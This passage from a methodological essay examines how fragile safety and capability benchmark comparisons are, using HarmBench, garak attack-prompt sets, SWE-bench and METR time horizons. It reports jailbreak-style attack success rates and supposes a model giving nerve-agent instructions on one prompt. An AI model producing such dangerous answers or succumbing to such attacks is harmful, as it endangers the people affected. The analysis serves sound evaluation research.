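A count from one set of instructions can be misleading. Under one version, an analyst would have to drop about 51 items to make Kimi look safer than GPT-4.1, but under another the two models have the same rate. The smallest count across all 12 versions is more informative. It is at most 13 for each pair in the table and at least 14 for the other eight pairs, whose reversal rates are all 1% or lower. This pattern is partly expected, because the smallest count and the reversal rate both depend on how close the gap comes to zero under the least favourable instructions.

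The 12 versions of the instructions form 66 pairs, and a conflict in any one pair counts as a reversal. The reversal rate is therefore not the probability that a second judge would disagree with the first.

The counts are also approximate, because Zhang excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that the software could not read. That is about 18 verdicts per model under each set of instructions, more than some of the counts in the table. Zhang found no sign that unreadable verdicts were more common under particular instructions.

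New instructions can reverse a comparison even when it would take many deletions to do so, because they can change the verdicts on many items at once. Reversing both verdicts on an item moves the gap twice as far as deleting it, so reversing both verdicts on 26 items could overturn a comparison that survives the deletion of any 50.

Most of the sensitivity came from the 100 HarmBench items that ask for copyrighted text. The harmful-response rate on these items varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in every other category and zero for harassment. A 39.6-point change on 100 items is about 40 verdicts per model. The gap between two models hardly changes if their verdicts change together, but it changes by about 40 items if only one model's verdicts do, which is more than most of the counts in the table. Zhang suggests that copyright answers are open to interpretation, for instance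 when a model paraphrases a protected text. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which instructions are right.

Changing the judge model can have an even larger effect. With two experts in use, *SafeStart* reports that unsafe answers rise by 30.3 points when judged by Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify harmful text, and by 1.48 points, or 7 of the 472 prompts, when judged by HarmBench's own classifier. The estimated number of items to drop falls from 144 to 8. *SafeStart* labels 67 of the 147 newly unsafe answers as degenerate (repetitive or incoherent), which may explain part of the disagreement.

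Capability benchmarks have the same weakness. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 reasonable test set-ups. In the standard set-up, gemma4-31b leads llama3.3-70b by 88.0% to 83.2%, so about 180 questions would have to be deleted to reverse their order. But in another set-up gemma4-31b scores only 30.6%, while llama3.3-70b scores at least 52% in every set-up. For models next to each other in the ranking, questions whose result depended on the set-up accounted for 95.7% of the gap on average.

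### Has anyone audited a safety benchmark this way?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of how many items must be dropped to reverse a comparison on a safety benchmark. Huang and colleagues' method for language model leaderboards removes votes rather than benchmark items. Parupudi works with single questions, but sorts them by whether the result is stable, not by how much they favour one model.

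The closest published audit, *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026), removes whole datasets or subject areas. It defines the "breakdown point" of a comparison as the smallest share of datasets whose removal leaves the leading model tied or behind. The ten leaderboards cover language, speech, images, video, tables and time series, but not safety. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the breakdown point averages 39% of subjects across pairs of top-20 models. On a time series benchmark scored by squared error, the average is 17%.

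Oh treats a comparison as fragile if this share is 20% or less, a threshold borrowed from robust statistics, where it applies to estimators facing arbitrary data corruption. This threshold would be a poor rule for pass/fail safety items because it would label almost every gap smaller than 20 points as fragile. Oh also writes that score gaps do not determine fragility. That is true for datasets, since one can contribute far more to a lead than another, but on pass/fail items the gap determines how many must be dropped.

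Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analyzed HarmBench item by item to test whether its score measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, and concluded that it doesn't. Statistical models with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and copyright requests predicted held-out answers better than any model with one ability. The items whose removal reverses a comparison could therefore all come from one kind of request, and a count over the whole benchmark would not show this.

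The data for an audit are already public. The Stanford AIMS Lab table has 32,400 results from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by another Stanford group. Its 81 models form 3,240 pairs. For pass/fail results, an analyst could calculate how many items must be dropped to reverse each comparison by subtracting one model's total from the other's and checking that each model passes at least one item the other fails. For a slope across the 81 models, the analyst would need to sort 400 numbers once, one for each item.

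The analyst would first have to decide what counts as a pass. In the HELM data, two language models grade each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues accept only a perfect score from both. A more lenient threshold would change the models' totals and the number of items that must be dropped to reverse a comparison. The analyst could instead keep the graded scores, which requires no threshold, and still find the exact number by sorting the paired differences.

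## When benchmark items are not an exchangeable sample

We can calculate how many items must be dropped to reverse a comparison without assuming anything about where the items came from. To treat that number as evidence about other prompts, we have to make an assumption, usually that the items are exchangeable. Safety benchmarks violate this assumption in several ways, and each requires a different way of removing items.

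### Removal as reweighting

For a difference between two average scores, one interpretation needs no assumption about sampling. Let d_i be the paired difference on item i, and give each of the n items a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The published result gives every item a weight of 1/n. Dropping a share a of the items sets their weights to zero and raises each of the others to

(1/n) × 1/(1 − a)

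If an analyst can choose any weights up to this limit, B looks safest when the items with the lowest differences each get the maximum weight. Then (1 − a)n items use up all the weight and the rest get none. The worst permitted weighting is therefore the same as dropping the share a of items with the highest differences. If no removal of that size reverses the result, neither does any reweighting in which no item's weight grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − a).

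In the 200-item comparison, only B was unsafe on 20 items and only A on 8, so dropping 12 items (6%) can produce a tie but not a reversal. Dropping 6% of the items multiplies the weight of each remaining item by 1/0.94, or about 1.064. A therefore does at least as well as B on every mix of these 200 items in which no item has more than 1.064 times its benchmark weight.

That guarantee is narrow, because the prompts a deployed model receives could easily differ from the benchmark by more than 6.4%. If weights may double, the limit corresponds to dropping half the items, and B can come out eight points ahead. The guarantee also covers only prompts in the benchmark, because reweighting cannot add missing ones.

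Random reweighting changes the result much less than worst-case reweighting. If the weights were drawn uniformly from all possible sets, A would lose its lead in the 200-item comparison only about 1% of the time. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, proposed such random weights as a routine check. They also tried weights based on clusters of prompts with similar results, using models from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. Scores shifted by up to 10% and ranks by up to five places out of 14.

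Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, limit reweighting differently. They place items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure the average distance weight must move along it to turn the benchmark's mix of difficulties into the mix an evaluator cares about. If the gap between two models changes with difficulty at a rate of at most L, this reweighting changes the overall gap by at most L times that distance. For a distance of 0.10, a six-point lead is sure to survive if L is below 0.6, or 60 points over the full scale. Ten of the 25 benchmarks they studied are at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulty, which they recommend as a neutral target when nobody knows the right mix.

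### The benchmark as a fixed instrument

Some evaluators may object to removing any items. They see a benchmark as a fixed instrument whose items define what the score measures, like the basket of goods behind a price index. On this view, removing 13 fraud prompts from a safety benchmark changes what it measures. If the items are fixed, they contribute no sampling error, and the only randomness comes from rerunning the models and the judge.

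Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench measures several separate abilities, so dropping mostly copyright requests would change which abilities count toward the score. The alternative is to treat the items as a sample from a population, but that population is often hard to describe. METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, writes in a note on the limitations of its method that the distribution behind its tasks "is not super well-defined" (METR, 2026).

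But few designers would defend every prompt as part of the definition. If they replaced one request for a phishing email with another, they would still call it the same benchmark. People also cite the results as evidence about a model's safety in general, not only on those prompts.

The disagreement is about what a second edition of the benchmark would have to keep. If it would have to keep the same prompts, the analyst can justify removing only defective ones. If it would have to keep the same categories in the same proportions, the analyst can remove prompts within categories but should preserve the proportions. If it could use any prompts of the same general kind, the analyst can reasonably remove prompts without restriction.

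### How much dependence is there?

To test whether the prompts in a benchmark are related, Ailem and colleagues shuffled each model's results across prompts. Shuffling keeps each model's average but breaks up any pattern across models. Prompts were significantly more similar in the real results than in the shuffled ones. This is weak evidence of dependence, because independently drawn prompts would produce the same outcome if some were harder than others for every model.

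Clustered standard errors are more informative. They apply when a benchmark contains groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. For a comparison of two models, Miller gives a formula equivalent to

standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups of D_c²)

where D_c is the sum of d_i − d̄ over the items in group c, and d̄ is the average difference. If related items tend to favour the same model, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, it stays about the same as the ordinary one.

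Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
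| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

When scoring a single model on DROP, the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A comparison between two models may need a smaller correction, because pairing their results cancels out the passage difficulty they share.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the texts of safety prompts cluster. Their statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered texts and approaches 1 for tight clusters. The three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66, which indicates mild clustering. Four sets of attack prompts from garak, a security scanner for language models, scored between 0.73 and 0.88. Llewellyn and colleagues note that people often write adversarial prompts by varying an attack that has already worked.

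They then ran the garak prompts on two small models and estimated that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On prompts that try to make a model output terminal control codes, the attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Mamba-2.8B and 21% against Pythia-2.8B. Weighting each cluster of similar prompts equally changed the rates to 25–26% and 24%, and weighting hand-labelled groups equally changed them to 20% and 23%. The hand-labelled groups therefore reverse the comparison without dropping any prompts. The original ranking gives more weight to attacks that are repeated often, so which ranking is right depends on whether an evaluator wants that weighting.

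The choice of unit matters for capability benchmarks too. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated the correlation among the combined scores of five fine-tuned versions of one model on a mathematics test and MMLU. It was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 code repositories. Resampling individual tasks left a leading group of 13 models that the tasks could not clearly separate. Resampling whole repositories left only 4. This does not show that clustering makes rankings more certain, because the single-task version drew only 268 tasks at a time, which adds noise, and Xu and colleagues consider 12 repositories too few for more than a stress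 test.

### Near-duplicates: removing whole groups

If a benchmark contains many rewordings of the same request, the analyst should remove all of them at once. Suppose the 200 items consist of 20 templates with ten rewordings each:

| Templates | Only B unsafe, per template | Only A unsafe, per template | Net, per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
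| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are still 20 and 8, and reversing the comparison still takes 13 items. But all 13 can come from the top two templates. Dropping those two leaves 7 items against B and 8 against A, so k_sign is 2 templates. An evaluator who had written two different requests instead might have reported the opposite result.

The clustered standard error leads to a similar conclusion. It is 4.9 points instead of 2.6, so the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from −3.6 to 15.6 and includes zero. (With only 20 groups, that interval is itself rough.)

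The item count can also be 13 when no removal of templates would reverse the result. If every template had one rewording on which only B was unsafe, and 8 templates also had one on which only A was unsafe, those 8 would have a net of 0 and the other 12 a net of 1. Dropping all 12 would produce a tie, and dropping any of the other 8 as well would not break it.

For a plain average of paired differences, sorting the groups by their summed differences gives the exact number that must be dropped to reverse the comparison, even if the groups differ in size. Defining the groups is harder when nobody has recorded which prompts share a template. Text clustering can suggest groups, but the analyst should try several similarity thresholds, because one that is too loose will merge unrelated requests and make the comparison look more fragile than it is.

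### Fixed quotas: limiting removals per category

Designers often decide in advance how many items each category of harm will have. A new edition would then contain different prompts in the same proportions, so items are at most exchangeable within a category. Suppose the 200 items have these quotas:

| Category | Items | Only B unsafe | Only A unsafe | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
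| Weapons | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Harassment | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Privacy | 50 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Without restrictions, an analyst could take all 13 items from fraud and leave that category with 37 prompts. Limiting removals to five per category prevents this. Under that limit, the removals that hurt A most are five fraud items and two from each other category. They lower the sum of the differences from 12 to 1, so A stays ahead. Reversing the result takes seven removals per category, or 28 items (14% of the benchmark), but 15 of those don't change the sum and are removed only to keep the categories equal in size. If an analyst removes unequal numbers of items from the categories, the comparison should use the average of the category results so that each category keeps its weight.

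The table also shows that A's entire lead comes from fraud, which a single count would not show. B did slightly better on the other three categories combined. An evaluator who cares mainly about weapons has no reason to prefer A.

Quotas affect random resampling less than they affect worst-case removal. When Xu and colleagues resampled tasks within each repository, the size of the leading group changed by at most one model on each of the five SWE-bench benchmarks.

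### Tasks ordered by difficulty

METR's tasks range from a second to more than 20 hours of human work, and they are not interchangeable, because only the long ones contain information about how a model copes with long work. METR's method, first described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fits this regression for each AI model:

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

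Here t is the time skilled people need for the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the log-odds are zero, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures capability rather than safety, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

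In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 79 families of related tasks among the 228. They call the assumption that all results are independent "certainly wrong" but add that the fitted curves may still be right.

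A few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated horizons without the 34 tasks whose text is public. Most changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks that METR rates at eight hours each. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks and took the fall to illustrate how much a few tasks can matter.

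An earlier, smaller set of tasks had the same problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

Removing a failure does not always raise a model's estimated horizon in this regression. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. An analyst counting how many tasks must be dropped to change a horizon therefore has to refit the curve after each removal.

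If all models share the same slope β, comparing two of them becomes much simpler. METR found that this version predicted results on held-out tasks best, and Nguyen and Fithian use it as their baseline. At the best fit, each model's horizon satisfies

Σ w_i × S_i = Σ w_i × p(t_i, h)

where S_i is the model's success rate on task i, w_i is the task's weight and p is the fitted probability of success. The right-hand side rises with h. Of two models that attempted the same tasks, the one with the larger weighted total of successes therefore has the longer horizon. The human times affect how far apart the two horizons are but not which is longer, so sorting works as it does for pass/fail items.

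METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so dropping one task raises the weights of the others in that family. Dropping whole families avoids this problem and accounts for the dependence among their tasks. Sorting the families by their weighted differences gives the exact number that must be dropped to reverse the comparison.

Human times matter for a claim about a single model, such as a horizon above eight hours. For such claims, the analyst should limit how many items can be dropped from each range of durations, so that some long tasks always remain. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI models. A few extra successes in that range can greatly lengthen a model's horizon without the model having become much more capable.

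Errors in the human times affect the trend in time horizons less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that allowed for such errors, whereas a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

By May 2026 the best models had reached the end of the scale, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Such tasks take people so long that any set of them is likely to be small, so the influence of single tasks will remain a concern.

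### Items chosen because an earlier model failed them

Benchmark designers sometimes keep only the prompts that defeated an existing model. Ailem and colleagues describe two examples from language understanding. People wrote the questions in ANLI to fool a model, and HellaSwag uses machine-written wrong answers that earlier models often mistook for right ones. This is a sensible way to make a benchmark hard, but it can create a gap between two models where none would otherwise exist.

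Suppose models A and B are each unsafe on 200 of 2,000 candidate prompts, including 80 on which both are unsafe. The designers keep only the 200 prompts that B failed. On this benchmark, B is unsafe 100% of the time and A 40%. Dropping items cannot reverse the result, because the benchmark contains no prompt that A failed and B passed. By this check, the result is as robust as possible, even though the two models are equally safe on the full set of candidates.

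Removing items cannot correct this bias, because it affects the whole benchmark. Running B again may reduce the gap if its failures were partly luck, but failures that B repeats will still contribute to it. The designers have to correct the bias when they select prompts. They can keep every prompt that at least one of the two models failed, and so discard only prompts on which both were safe. The benchmark then has 320 prompts, with 120 on which only A was unsafe and 120 on which only B was, so the models tie again. If the discarded prompts no longer exist, an evaluator can still compare models that had no part in the selection, although a close relative of B may share its weaknesses.

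### Defective items

An evaluator who knows roughly how many items are faulty can compare that number with the number that must be dropped to reverse the comparison. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes research by Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues, which found that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid. The article uses "benchmark" for both a whole test and a single question, so this figure is only a loose guide to the share of faulty items. In one case, the grading marked "5 dollars" as wrong because the stored answer was "$5". In another, correcting a benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

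If one in twenty items were defective, that would be 10 of the 200, fewer than the 13 needed to reverse the comparison. On larger benchmarks, defects at this rate could reverse a gap of less than about five points, but only if they fell almost entirely on items that count against one model. If the defects were spread at random, their effects would tend to cancel out.

Looking for the faulty items is better than relying on an average rate. Koyejo and Truong's method identifies questions with unusual patterns of results across models, then has a language model assess them before people review them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had demonstrable flaws. That figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

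For a comparison of two models, a reviewer needs to read only the items on which they disagree, 28 in the example, ideally without knowing which model each item favours. Dropping the faulty items reverses the result only if those favouring A outnumber those favouring B by at least 13. If 9 of the 20 items favouring A and 3 of the 8 favouring B are faulty, A still leads 11 to 5. Items on which the models agree matter only if the reviewer also corrects wrong verdicts, since a correction can turn an agreement into a disagreement.

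Even a small share of defective tasks can invalidate claims about very high reliability. METR explains that if 2% of its tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and the estimated length of task that a model completes 99% of the time would be zero for every model. Measuring that length would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of durations and an error rate well below 1%.

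### When one item is the finding

Some safety claims are about whether a model can do something at all, rather than how it behaves on average. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent in response to one prompt out of 200, that response shows it can. Dropping the prompt removes the failure from the results table, but the model still gave the answer, so the finding is not weak just because it depends on one item. The useful checks are whether the instructions would work, whether the judge read the answer correctly, and how often the model repeats it.

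The same applies when an evaluator gives severe failures more weight. Suppose one of the 8 items on which only A was unsafe is serious enough to count as 20 ordinary failures. The weighted total is then 27 against A and 20 against B, so B looks safer. Without that item, the totals are 7 against A and 20 against B, so A looks safer again. Dismissing the result as fragile would mean ignoring the most severe failure by either model. The weight of 20 is open to argument, and the evaluator should defend it directly.

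A single new observation can overturn a claim that something never happens, but no deletion can. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. One useful design would refute that claim, however many failures preceded it.

For such claims, the number of independent items matters most. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 200 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5%. If the prompts are so similar that they count as only 36 independent ones, as the largest ratio found by Llewellyn and colleagues would imply, the limit rises to 8%.

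### Comparisons chosen after seeing the scores

Evaluators often choose which comparison to report after seeing the results. This does not change how many items must be dropped to reverse the comparison, but it weakens the evidence that number provides. For example, six models form 15 pairs. If the 20-to-8 split was chosen as the most lopsided of the 15, its p-value of 0.036 is no longer valid. The simplest correction multiplies it by 15, giving 0.54.

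This problem is inherent at the top of a leaderboard, because a model in first place is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Xu and colleagues estimate the effect by drawing random sets of tasks, ranking the models on each set, and measuring how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models, the two tied leaders solved 79.2% of the 500 tasks. The estimated inflation is 0.9 percentage points, which is four or five tasks. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

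The size of this effect depends on which model the leader is compared with. The leader's advantage shrinks by the full four or five tasks against a baseline that the evaluator chose beforehand, but by only about one against the fourth-place model, because that model's score also contains some luck (0.69 points by the same estimate). The third-place model trails by two tasks, so dropping three is enough to put it ahead of either leader, provided it solved at least one task that that leader did not.

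Developers may also test many versions privately and submit only the one with the best score. Yang and Chen calculate how large a lead must be to remain convincing after such a search. Under one set of assumptions, a lead found by testing 27 private versions must be as large as one found in 5 to 19 independent attempts. This equivalent number of attempts is lower when the versions' scores are strongly correlated, because near-identical versions differ little in score. Outsiders never see the unsubmitted versions, so they cannot measure this correlation.

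On the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, private selection hardly affects the conclusion. Yang and Chen tested the lead of each model over the one ranked just below it, and 391 of the 394 leads were too small to be significant even without correcting for selection.

The safest remedy is to name the two models before running the benchmark. If that is no longer possible, an evaluator can pick the apparent winner on one half of the items and compare the models on the other half, splitting by template or category where the items come in groups. This removes nearly all of the bias, as Xu and colleagues confirmed in simulations with a related correction, but the comparison is less precise because it uses only half the items.
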